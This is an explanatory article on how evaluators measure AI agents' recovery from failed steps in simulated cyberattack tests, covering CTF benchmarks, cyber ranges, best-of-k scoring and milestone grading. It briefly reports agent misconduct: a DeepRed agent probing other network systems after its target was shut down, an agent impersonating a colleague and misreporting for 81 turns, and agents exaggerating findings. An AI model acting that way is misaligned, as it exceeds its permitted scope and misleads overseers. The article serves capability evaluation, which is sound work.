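# How AI agents recover from failed steps in multi-stage cyberattack tests, and how capture-the-flag and cyber-range evaluations measure it

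## What multi-stage attack tests are, and what counts as recovery

In a multi-stage attack test, an AI system attempts a simulated cyberattack that takes many actions, each building on earlier ones. AI developers, government institutes and university groups run these tests to learn how much of an attack a system can carry out without human help. The evaluators build the target machine or network for the test, so no real organisation is harmed. In most attempts some steps fail. For example, a command returns an error, an apparent weakness turns out not to exist, or a password that worked on one machine fails on the next. How far an attempt gets depends partly on how often steps succeed and partly on what happens after one fails.

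### The agent and its memory

The system under test is an agent, which is a language model that a program runs in a loop. On each pass, the model reads the task and the history so far, writes some reasoning and requests an action, usually a terminal command. The program executes the command, adds the output to the history and starts the next pass. The loop continues until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. The software around the model (its prompts, tools, memory and the loop) is the scaffold, which many papers call the harness. One attempt from a fresh start is a run, and the full record of its text, actions and outputs is a transcript.

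Some failures come from the scaffold. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned the transcripts of failed question-answering runs. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had cut off the coordinating agent partway, and in 25 of those the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Someone who graded only the answers would have attributed these failures to the model.

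The model carries over from earlier passes only what the scaffold feeds back to it, and this must fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can read at once. A long attack produces more history than fits, so some scaffolds drop the oldest entries and others use compaction, which replaces old history with a summary. Both methods can lose information. In the desktop-software tests in *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents saw only their 20 most recent screenshots, so a mistake could drop out of view while the file it had altered stayed altered. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified". But they also cite a compaction method called ACON that cut peak context use by 26–54% and still raised success on office and question-answering tasks.

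### The tests and the stages of an attack

The simpler kind of test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a security exercise that the agent solves by obtaining a hidden string, the flag, from a target system. CTF designers normally make sure that a route to the flag exists, often just one. But Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* that real systems may have no exploitable weakness at all. This difference matters for recovery because an agent at a dead end in a CTF can safely assume that it has missed something.

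A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an attack can run safely. The agent has to break into one machine and work its way to others, and the evaluators may define milestones, which are checkable intermediate points. In tests by Deng and colleagues, 104 web-security tasks typically needed one to three steps each, while successful attacks on a network of five Windows machines chained five to ten.

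Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems, divide an intrusion into stages, and tests of AI agents use the same stages. Reconnaissance is finding out what is there. Enumeration is listing the services running on each machine and the possible ways in. Exploitation is using a weakness to gain access. After that come privilege escalation, which is getting more rights on a machine than the first foothold gave, and lateral movement, which is using one machine to reach the next. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a final stage, reporting, which is part of the professional service and matters little to an attacker.

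Later stages use what earlier stages find. A password found during reconnaissance may be useless until the agent reaches a login page forty actions later. Failed steps are also a normal part of the work. Deng and colleagues describe testers as searching broadly, then following promising leads in depth, and repeatedly deciding when to abandon a path. A probe that finds nothing was often still worth trying, so the number of failed steps is a poor measure of skill.

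### Four kinds of failed step

A failed step is an action or a line of attack that does not bring the agent closer to its goal. Some catalogues of these failures are too detailed to apply reliably. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) used language models as judges to sort 6,967 mistakes by coding and terminal agents into 78 types in 10 families. Two judges agreed fairly well on the family of a mistake (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but kappa was only 0.30 for the exact type. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses just three groups: failures of reasoning, of control flow and of action. For cyberattacks, it is more useful to sort failures by what the agent would have to change, which gives four kinds.

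In a faulty action, the agent picks the right weakness but executes the attack badly, by issuing a malformed command or calling a tool that is not installed. When Deng and colleagues coded 200 transcripts of failed penetration-testing runs, missing tools and incorrect syntax accounted for 26% of the failures. Such errors can be fixed without changing the agent's plan. Giving one system the documentation for the missing tools raised its completion of the web tasks from 27% to 38%.

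An agent with a wrong hypothesis may fail even though every command runs as intended. For example, it might believe a service is vulnerable when it is not, and attack it in ten different ways. The closest category in the same 200 transcripts is premature commitment to a single path, at 16%.

Information that the agent once had but no longer had when it needed it caused 18% of the failures. Typically, the agent found credentials early on, lost them by the time exploitation began, and then either searched for them again or failed to log in.

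The last kind is a changed environment, where the agent's picture of the target was once right but is now out of date. For example, a login session expires, a service crashes, or the agent's own password guesses lock an account. Deng and colleagues have no category for this. Wang and colleagues traced only one of 95 failed runs to it, but in 92 of those runs no action touched a shared or outside system, so there was little for the agents to disturb. Agents can disturb far more in an attack on a live network, so the existing counts may well understate the problem.

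The first failure an evaluator sees often results from an earlier one. Rahman and colleagues found that faulty actions were the largest category of mistakes, at 45.1%, but only 35% of these were new errors. The rest followed from earlier problems. Among reasoning mistakes, 69% were new. A wrong hypothesis can therefore show up as a burst of malformed commands. The mix of failures also changes with the length of the attack chain. Deng and colleagues found that better tooling resolved 68% of failures on the short web tasks, but 79% of failures on the five-machine network persisted despite it. The exact shares are dated because that comparison included models only up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

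### The parts of recovery

An agent recovers when it notices a failed step, changes something relevant and makes progress again. Recovery is easier to measure when it is split into noticing the failure, diagnosing it, choosing what to do next and resuming the task, because an agent can succeed at one part and fail at the next. Nearly all direct measurements of recovery come from coding, office and desktop work, so they show where it tends to fail but not how often agents recover in cyberattacks.

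An agent can easily notice a failed step when the target returns an error message, but many failed steps produce none. Hu and colleagues found that in real failures of desktop agents, errors became visible a median of 17 steps after the step that caused them. They then had agents take over such runs up to 25 steps after the mistake, without telling them anything was wrong. Across six agents and six takeover points, the agents noticed the error at most 44.0% of the time and completed at most 25.5% of tasks, counting a task as completed if any of three tries succeeded.

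An agent can also recover from a mistake without noticing it, or notice it and still fail. Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents showed no sign in their reasoning of noticing their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet solved 72% of the tasks because failing tests put them back on course. Agents working in a terminal usually did notice, but solved only 19%. Feedback from the environment seems to matter at least as much as whether the agent notices its mistake, and an agent attacking a target can't count on feedback as helpful as a failing test.

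Diagnosing means finding the action or belief that caused the failure. Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of their failed runs the transcript already contained evidence against the error, and that in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Agents made some response in 34 of the 95 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Typically the agent planned a different next move but still held the false belief behind its earlier failures, and it was soon repeating failed steps again. The sample contains only failed runs, so it cannot be used to calculate a recovery rate. A language model annotated the runs, and the paper gives no figures for its agreement with human readers.

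Once an agent knows what went wrong, it can repair the step, try another route or return to an earlier point. Repair suits a malformed command, another route suits a false belief about a service, and going back makes most sense when the agent has left its environment in a bad state. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) returned an agent to various points in desktop tasks it had failed. Every mid-run point beat a full restart, mostly when the agent had few tries, and the gap narrowed as tries increased. Agents left to decide for themselves seldom went back, while a separate policy that was given a specific earlier state to restore succeeded more than ten times as often. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated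 the mistake.

Resuming the task is the easiest part of recovery to overlook. An agent may seem to be back on track when it is not, because a screen can look right while a hidden setting has changed. Bang and colleagues check for this by starting from the supposedly recovered state and replaying the remaining steps of a run known to succeed. They count the recovery only if the task then succeeds. For an attack, the comparable evidence would be that the agent reaches a new milestone.

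Repetition is trying the same thing again with nothing relevant changed. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company whose task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It can be hard to judge what counts as a relevant change. An identical second attempt can be sensible after a network timeout, because the cause may have gone away by itself. But ten differently worded commands against a service that has no weakness are still repetition, because the agent still falsely believes there is one. Software can count identical commands, but someone has to read the transcript to judge whether anything relevant changed.

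### Why recovery matters more in longer chains

Suppose an attack needs n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the agent recovers from a failed step with probability r. A step then comes out right either at once or after a recovery, and the whole chain succeeds with probability

(p + (1 − p)r)ⁿ

The table shows results for p = 0.95. The longest chain has 32 steps, the length of one range that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses.

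| Steps in the chain | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 95% |
| 32 | 19% | 44% | 85% |

These illustrative figures use assumed rates, not measurements. If each step has a 5% chance of failing, an agent that never recovers still completes a five-step task about three times in four. Over 32 steps, about four runs in five include at least one failed step, so the outcome of most runs depends on whether the agent recovers. Recovering from 90% of failed steps raises the chance of completing the task as much as cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.5%.

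The formula wrongly treats steps as independent, and the evidence on how this affects its predictions is mixed. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of requests to simulated web services. The models succeeded on 74.4% of 20-part chains, while multiplying the success rates of the separate parts predicts 41.4%. Part of the gap arises because the grading skips some intermediate checks. The rest is probably due to correlation between steps. A model that handles the early parts of a given simulated world tends to handle the later ones, so failures are concentrated in fewer runs.

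*Beyond pass@1* (2026) derives the opposite, that positively correlated errors make long chains succeed less often than they would if errors were independent. It infers this from a wider spread in the number of failures, but a wider spread does not imply a smaller chance of having none. With two steps, the chance that both succeed equals the chance under independence plus the covariance of the failures, so a positive correlation raises it.

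Errors damage long chains when they lead to further errors. Rahman and colleagues found that in software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the rate rose from 5.3% to 58.1%. Hard tasks produce more wrong steps throughout, which must explain some of this increase, but probably not all of it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which planting wrong outputs in a model's history lowered its later accuracy. A value of p measured on fresh starts is therefore too high for an agent that has already made an error.

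Because some errors cannot be undone, it also matters how soon the agent recovers. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each clean step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken in the faulty state has a 5% chance of ending the run permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without recovery, compared with about 60% when the agent has a 25% chance of recovering at each faulty step.

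Evaluators also usually set a token budget, a limit on the text a model may read and write in one run, and failed steps use it up. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) shows that when a fixed number of retries has to cover a whole chain, a longer chain leaves fewer retries for each step. So r falls as n grows, which the formula does not account for.

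A more basic obstacle is that few tests record r at all. A survey of 81 papers on AI penetration testing by He and colleagues found that success-or-failure scores still dominate the benchmarks. Wan and colleagues observe that a pass looks the same whether the agent recovered from an authentication error or never met one. Studies of failure do not reliably measure recovery either. *Aegis* (2025) examines 142 failed runs but leaves out errors that the agent corrected itself without affecting the outcome, which are the recoveries. Rahman and colleagues report recovery in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake, but they count a run as recovered only if it finally solves the task. An agent that recovers twice and then runs out of time is therefore counted as never having recovered.

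The formula implies that agents with very different recovery rates can get the same final score. Suppose one agent gets 97.5% of its steps right and never recovers from a failure, a second gets 95% right and recovers from half its failures, and a third gets 75% right and recovers from 90% of its failures. All three complete 44% of 32-step chains. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs either to examine transcripts with the failed steps marked or to plant a failure and record what the agent does next.

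## Capture-the-flag scores: solved or not solved

Most published tests of AI agents' hacking skills are capture-the-flag benchmarks, which count the tasks an agent solved. A program can grade each answer instantly by comparing two strings, so the tests are cheap to run and their results are hard to dispute. When an agent tries each task only once, its score gives almost no information about how it recovers from failed steps. Repeated runs give more, but evaluators often lose that information when they combine the results.

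### How a benchmark is built and scored

A CTF benchmark is a fixed set of tasks whose flags the evaluator knows. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, software exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and miscellaneous problems. For each task, the agent receives a short description and starter files, and works from a Linux machine. Many tasks also include a server that holds the real flag.

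In one example, the agent has to get past a login page protected by one-time passwords. It receives a copy of the site's code, which contains the login details, the flaw and a dummy flag. The agent can therefore study the target in private, and it loses only time when an attempt fails.

Old competition tasks often no longer run, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for each one to check automatically that it can still be solved. They measure difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve the task in the original competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The agent scores 1 if it submits the right flag, or if the flag appears in the output of one of its commands, and 0 otherwise.

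### Cybench from 2024 to 2026

Of the eight models in the first Cybench tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks (17.5%), followed by GPT-4o (12.5%). The weakest model solved 5%. No model working without hints solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. Each model had one attempt per task. Each task counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the top two models were only two tasks apart.

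This set-up gave the agent few opportunities to recover from a failed step. It had 15 turns, or passes through its loop, so spending six on a false lead left nine. The model saw only the opening prompt and its last three exchanges, so it lost anything it had learned earlier unless it kept copying that information into its notes.

In April 2025, the best score on Princeton's *Cybench Leaderboard* was only 25%, from OpenAI's o3-mini. Scores then rose quickly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes Cybench results in its system cards, the technical reports it releases with new models.

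| Model | Results from | Published | Tasks run | Average success in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Zhang and colleagues | 2024 | 40 | 17.5% |
| o3-mini | Princeton | April 2025 | 40 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 39 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 39 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | 35 | 100% |

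Better models account for much of this rise, but probably not all of it. Anthropic's agents had a code editor and could manage several terminal sessions at once, so the later scores also reflect a better scaffold. Anthropic also left out some tasks because of infrastructure and time constraints. It later reported a score of 79% for Opus 4.5, on a set with two fewer tasks. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected earlier results because its grader had marked some right answers as wrong. The training data of later models may also have included solutions to these competition tasks.

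Cybench is saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks in each of ten attempts, and Anthropic now considers the test "no longer sufficiently informative".

### AISI's graded suite

AISI has its own suite of 96 CTF-style tasks, sorted by the experience a person would need to solve them. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 70-task subset contains 18 tasks for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Grading the tasks by difficulty keeps the suite useful for longer, because the hard tasks can still show differences between models that solve all the easy ones.

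No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The score averages five runs per task, each with a limit of up to 50 million tokens. On the two easiest tiers, where the limit was 2.5 million tokens, the news site The Decoder reports that the model scored about 95% on non-expert tasks and 85% on apprentice tasks. The expert tasks had a token limit twenty times higher, so the drop from 85% to 73% understates how much harder they are.

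AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and uses these estimates to calculate time horizons. It estimates that six tasks would take eight hours or more. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved all six in every run, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Its failures on that task under the limit would have looked like a lack of skill, but they happened because it ran out of tokens.

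### Hack The Box's ten fresh attempts

Hack The Box runs hacking exercises and a testing platform for AI agents. For *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026), it gave ten models the same ten web-security challenges ten times each, for 1,000 runs in total. Each run began on a fresh copy of the target and ended after at most 100 turns. Runs earned no partial credit, and the agent had to submit the flag itself, so one that printed the flag and overlooked it would fail this test but succeed on Cybench.

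All ten models used identical agent code, tools and prompts, so no developer could gain an advantage by tuning the scaffold to its own model. But a single scaffold can still suit some models better than others, so a model's score may not be the best it can achieve. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents a live terminal and took the best of three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% to 20% while GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10%.

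Most models solved the easy challenges almost every time, but all models did much worse on the medium ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved two hard challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one of them once, and the other models solved none. Hack The Box reports that agents facing hard challenges often ran out of turns or repeated themselves without making progress, and that smaller or older models often tried only basic attacks and had "no plan B" when these failed. Both observations are plausible, but the company gives no counts. The models date from around the end of 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

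### Irregular's web study

*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Wiz Research and Irregular, gives more detail about what went wrong. Wiz is a cloud-security company, and Irregular tests AI models for security risks. They built ten challenges from flaws that had exposed real organisations. The companies had an experienced penetration tester solve all ten, then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

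All three models solved the same nine challenges and failed the same one. In the failed challenge, credentials for the target were in the history of public code repositories on another website. No agent looked there in any run, and the agents kept attacking the target directly, where there was nothing to find. This was a wrong hypothesis, as described in the previous section, and more attempts of the same kind could not have corrected it. All three models ran in Irregular's scaffold, so the prompt may have contributed to their all missing the credentials.

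Another challenge required finding a folder that its owner had left open to the internet. The human tester would normally find such a folder early on with a standard search tool. The agents instead wrote their own search scripts and lists of likely names, and they found the folder only if its name was on their list. The agents that missed it moved on to more sophisticated attacks. Their change of approach resembled recovery, but they had misdiagnosed the failure, treating the search as finished when it had been too narrow.

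Wiz Research and Irregular also ran a broader version, in which they asked agents to find vulnerabilities anywhere on the domain hosting all the challenges. Agents often found several flags, but not all nine they had found before, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites, tested surface-level issues and were less likely to follow a promising lead in depth. The human tester narrowed the search as interesting signs appeared.

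The increase in cost is hard to interpret as a measure of recovery. Cost per success is the total spent on all runs, including the failed ones, divided by the number of successes. It rises if agents waste more effort before finding a flag or if they find fewer flags. An agent that abandons good leads too early can have the same cost per success as one that pursues bad leads too long.

### Single attempts, averages and the best of k

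Agents behave differently from run to run, even on the same task, so evaluators have several ways to turn runs into a score. Suppose an agent solves a given task in a fraction p of its runs. A single attempt gives a noisy estimate of p. An average over several attempts estimates the same quantity with less noise, and many papers call either one pass@1. Best-of-k success, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k fresh runs succeeds. If the runs are independent, this is

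1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Evaluators calculate either measure for each task and then average across tasks.

Scores on different measures are not comparable. The appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists pass@1 results for Cybench and AISI's suite, pass@8 for a smart-contract test by Anthropic and pass@16 for OpenAI's cyber ranges. OpenAI runs each of its CTF tasks 16 times and reports pass@12. If only one of the 16 runs succeeds, 12 runs picked at random have a 75% chance of including it, so the agent can earn three-quarters of the credit for the task. OpenAI describes the figure as covering "the best set of rollouts", and if that means the best 12 runs, the agent would earn full credit.

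Best-of-k success is the right measure for questions about attackers who can retry cheaply and unnoticed, because they mainly need to succeed once. In three of the web challenges, agents found the flag in only 30% to 60% of runs, but Wiz Research and Irregular counted all three as solved. They reasoned that a run costs about $2, a handful of repeats would probably not trigger an alarm, and four or five runs are likely to find the flag. Five runs find it at least once 83% of the time at a 30% success rate, and 99% of the time at 60%.

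The success rate over several fresh runs is a poor measure of recovery. Between runs, the evaluator resets the target and clears the agent's history, including any false belief that was blocking its progress, so the agent has less to correct itself. Suppose a task has one right line of attack. The agent picks it first with probability q, and if it picks wrongly, it recovers within the run with probability r. A single run then succeeds with probability q + (1 − q)r. The table compares three hypothetical agents.

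| Agent | First choice right (q) | Recovers from a wrong choice (r) | One run | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses badly, never recovers | 30% | 0% | 30% | 83% | 97% |
| Chooses badly, often recovers | 30% | 60% | 72% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Chooses well, never recovers | 72% | 0% | 72% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

With ten attempts, an agent that never recovers from a failed step scores 97%, though it succeeds only in runs where it happens to start well. The open-folder challenge worked in much the same way, since each new run was another chance to write a list that included the right name. The single-run average is better because it separates the first two agents, but it cannot distinguish frequent recovery from good first choices, even with more runs.

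The gap between a model's average score and its best of k is still useful because it shows failures on tasks the model can solve. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 93% on Cybench but solved every task that Anthropic ran at least once in 30 attempts, so all its failed runs were on tasks it solved in other runs. The gap was much wider on the ten long attack scenarios in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, where OpenAI's newest model averaged 59% but solved nine scenarios at least once. If each scenario had the same number of runs, the model failed about a third of the time on scenarios it was able to complete. Irregular says these scenarios test recovery from intermediate failures, among other things, but the score only measures completion, so it doesn't show how many of those failed runs got stuck after an error.

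An average success rate doesn't show this distinction without a task-by-task breakdown. A model could score 73% on expert tasks by always solving about three-quarters of them and never solving the rest, or by solving each task about three times in four. In the first case, the model probably lacks some knowledge or skill. Better recovery would help most in the second case, where the model has what it needs for every task but fails in about a quarter of its runs.

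A task that an agent never solves is also informative if the agent has made enough attempts. Starting over does not help an agent that never has the right idea, as in the challenge that all three models failed. But after ten failures in ten attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, and after five failures in five attempts it could be as high as 45%. Many tasks with a score of zero in these benchmarks may therefore have a low but nonzero success rate.

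### Successes without failures and failures without causes

An agent may solve a challenge without any failed steps. In one web challenge, an agent recognised the target's software from the format of an error page, immediately identified which misconfiguration to check for, and had the flag in six steps. Another challenge took 23 steps across several parts of an application. Each counts as one solved task. Publishing the number of steps would help a little, but a long run can contain few errors, and a short one can include a recovery. The rise in Cybench scores is therefore equally consistent with models recovering better and with models having more knowledge and seldom making mistakes.

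A failure is no easier to interpret than a success. The agent may never have noticed that its approach was failing, or it may have noticed and picked another bad one. GPT-5.5 reached its token limit on AISI's long task. Some of the failures that Anthropic recorded were correct answers that its grader rejected. All of these score zero, so a developer cannot tell from the score whether to improve the model's knowledge, its memory or its willingness to abandon a plan. The most useful failed runs are probably those on tasks that the same agent solved in other runs. Comparing the transcripts of a failed run and a successful one can show where they diverged, and whether the agent got past the same obstacle in the successful run or never met it.

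The design of CTF tasks also limits what they can show about recovery. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a CTF task typically demonstrates a single skill in a self-contained way, and AISI says the same of even its expert tasks. Most have one short intended route, so an agent has few places to fall back to and loses little progress by starting again. In a long attack, an agent has to decide which of its earlier findings still hold after a failure, but most CTF tasks end before that becomes difficult.

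The flag also makes recovery easier than it would be in a real attack, because an agent that hasn't found it knows it isn't finished. Wiz Research and Irregular found that a clear end point kept agents working after partial progress. Without one, the agents reported false positives, exaggerated minor findings and had trouble telling useful access from noise.

Wiz Research and Irregular also tried an agent on a real incident, where there was no flag to find. Investigators gave it three directories from an initial search of the affected server. The agent spent about an hour and 500 tool calls trying variations of sophisticated attacks on them, without success. A human investigator then searched far more widely and found the exposed service in about five minutes. Wiz Research and Irregular summarize the difference as AI repeating variations of an approach while humans switch to a new one.

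One incident is weak evidence for that conclusion. The human had watched the agent fail before starting, and used a list of possible addresses almost six times as long as the one that had produced the agent's three directories. The agent did fail to recover, because it trusted the starting point it had been given. A fair comparison would have given both the same starting point and included more than one case.

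## Partial credit: scoring the steps before the flag

When only the flag counts, every run that misses it scores zero, so evaluators award partial credit to tell these runs apart. They have three ways to award it. They can ask the agent a series of questions as it works, check its transcript against a list of milestones, or have a language model grade the transcript. These methods show how far an agent got, but they give much weaker evidence of how it dealt with failed steps.

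### Questions set in advance

Zhang and colleagues divided the Cybench tasks into subtasks, each a question with a fixed answer. The one-time-password task from the previous section has five subtasks, in which the agent must identify the file that contains the login details, the file that contains the flaw, two more details about the flaw, and finally the flag. The agent gets the questions in order, with up to five turns and one submission for each, and keeps its memory from one question to the next.

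This produces two scores in addition to the ordinary flag score. Subtask-guided performance is whether the agent gets the flag after working through the questions. Subtask performance is the share of questions it answers correctly. In one run of the password task, GPT-4o got four of the five questions right, including the flag, so it scored 1 on subtask-guided performance and 0.8 on subtask performance.

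| Model | Flag without questions | Flag after questions | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

These 2024 models are long out of date, but the table shows how much the choice of score matters. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the most questions correctly but found only four of the 40 flags.

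The questions also reduce how much the agent has to recover on its own. GPT-4o gave one wrong answer, when asked which file contained the flaw, and the next question named the right file, correcting the mistake before the agent could waste effort on it. Agents also get only one try at each question, so they can't correct a wrong answer themselves.

Comparing the guided and unguided scores shows roughly how much such corrections help. With a live terminal and the best of three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 20% of flags without the questions and 27.5% with them. With the questions, it solved a task that had taken the first human team 2 hours and 3 minutes, but without them it solved none that had taken longer than 11 minutes. Part of the gain may come from extra turns, because a run with five questions allows 25 turns and an unguided run allows 15. Correcting a wrong hypothesis doesn't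 help an agent that lacks the skill to act on the right one. On the hardest task, a cryptography problem, the questions pointed to the right kind of attack, but no model could carry it out.

### Checking a run against milestones

The evaluator applies milestones after the run ends, so they don't give the agent hints. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) used them for DeepRed, a benchmark of ten fairly easy challenges. In each challenge, the agent has up to 60 actions to attack a complete virtual machine from a second one. In early trials no agent fully solved any of the ten, so scoring only by flags would have given every agent zero.

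The researchers turned each write-up, a published account of how someone solved a challenge, into an ordered list of milestones such as identifying a service, recovering credentials, gaining a first foothold and obtaining administrator rights. The agent gets credit for reaching a milestone, whichever tool it used. Evaluators score cyber ranges in a similar way. AISI counts the steps an agent completes on its ranges, and the AgentCyberRange benchmark checks for markers on individual machines.

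Al-Kaswan and colleagues ran ten models three times on each challenge. GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 35% of milestones on average, the next four models reached 20% to 22%, and the weakest reached 5%. The study excluded models above a price ceiling, so these results do not cover the best agents of April 2026. Using more tokens did not reliably help. MiMo-V2 Flash used 58.1 million tokens per challenge to reach 20% of milestones, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 31.9 million to reach 35%.

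Most models averaged more than 40 actions per run, but agents made most of their progress in the first 20 and then tended to get lost. Some kept repeating commands that had failed, others started over several times, and many redid earlier work because they had not saved the results. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that the agents knew the tools well enough but had trouble revising a failed plan and combining what they had observed.

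That conclusion is plausible, but it comes from reading transcripts, and the researchers give no counts of repeated commands or abandoned plans. The early plateau is weaker evidence than it looks, because later milestones are usually harder and would slow even an agent that recovered from every failure it could fix.

DeepRed recorded one failure that no milestone list covers. During a run, the target machine was shut down, but a fault left the agent running. The agent responded by scanning the local network and probing other systems as new targets until the researchers noticed and stopped it.

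### Two runs with the same milestone score

A milestone count doesn't show how often an agent recovered from failed steps. Suppose an attack has ten milestones, and two agents each reach the first six. Agent A gets each of the six right on the first try, then fails at the seventh and stops. Agent B fails at four of the first six, recovers each time, and then fails at the seventh without recovering.

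| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones reached | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Right at the first try | 6 of 7 attempted | 2 of 7 attempted |
| Failed steps | 1 | 5 |
| Recoveries | 0 | 4 |
| Recovery rate | 0% | 80% |

The scores match because both agents have the same chance of getting past a milestone. Using the formula from the first section, p + (1 − p)r, that chance is 6/7 + (1/7 × 0) for agent A and 2/7 + (5/7 × 4/5) for agent B. Both come to 6/7, or 86%.

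The two agents would perform very differently under other conditions. If a less familiar network halved their chance of succeeding on the first try, agent A's chance of passing each milestone would fall from 86% to 43%. Agent B's would fall only to 83%, assuming it recovered as often as before. But if a defender locked out any intruder after three failed steps, agent A would still reach six milestones and agent B would reach four at most.

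Even with the failed steps marked, one run per agent is very little evidence. Agent A failed once, so at the 95% confidence level its true recovery rate could be anything up to 95%. Agent B's could be as low as 34%. Runs with few errors provide the least evidence about recovery, so evaluators need more runs to measure it as agents improve. The rate can also depend on how evaluators treat failures that are unresolved when a run ends. If agent B had run out of tokens while still working on the seventh milestone, its recovery rate would be 80% or 100%, depending on the convention for such failures.

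### Language models as judges

Human raters for DeepRed often needed several hours to mark each transcript by hand at first, and somewhat under an hour once they knew the challenges. So Al-Kaswan and colleagues automated the marking in two stages. One model summarises the transcript, and a second checks the summary against the milestone list.

They also compared this method with human raters, using 60 transcripts that two people had each marked independently. The two raters agreed well (kappa 0.78). The best pair of models, Gemini 3 Flash as summariser and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, reached a kappa of 0.72 with the raters. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, all four judges agreed with the raters less than chance would predict (kappa below zero). The problem was Grok's summaries, since it did well as a judge when it read Gemini's (0.71).

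An evaluator who wanted to use this method to measure recovery would have to validate it again, because the agreement of 0.72 applies only to whether the agent reached each milestone. A summary can include every milestone and still omit the failed attempts between them, which an evaluator needs to count recoveries.

CTFJudge gives its judge a broader task. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, had one model summarise an expert's write-up and another summarise the agent's transcript. A third then compared the two summaries and scored the agent on six factors: understanding of the vulnerability, thoroughness of reconnaissance, exploitation method, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The combined score is the CTF Competency Index,

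CCI = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w₆F₆

where each F is the score on one factor and the weights w add up to 1. Shao and colleagues weighted all six equally, so the index is a plain average.

Adaptability, defined as how the agent handles unexpected situations, is the factor closest to recovery. Its score dropped sharply in failed runs, as did those for efficiency and exploitation method, while the scores for reconnaissance and understanding of the vulnerability changed little. Failing agents seem to have understood the vulnerability but couldn't adapt when their attacks went badly.

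There is good reason to doubt that reading, because the judge could see whether each run had found the flag and may have marked down adaptability when the run failed. The three runs that Shao and colleagues describe in detail are consistent with this. In each, the judge gave all six factors the same score: 1.0 for a successful run, 0.75 for one that nearly succeeded, and 0.0 for a hopeless one. If scores often move together like this, six factors give an evaluator little more information than one would.

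The adaptability scores in these runs also do not measure how often an agent recovers from failed steps. The successful run got full marks for tailoring its plan to what it found, though the description mentions no failed step. In the run that scored 0.75, the agent rebuilt an image containing the flag but could not read it. It tried two decoding tools, both failed because of restrictions in the test environment, and it gave up. An agent that may never have needed to recover therefore scored higher than one that tried to recover and failed.

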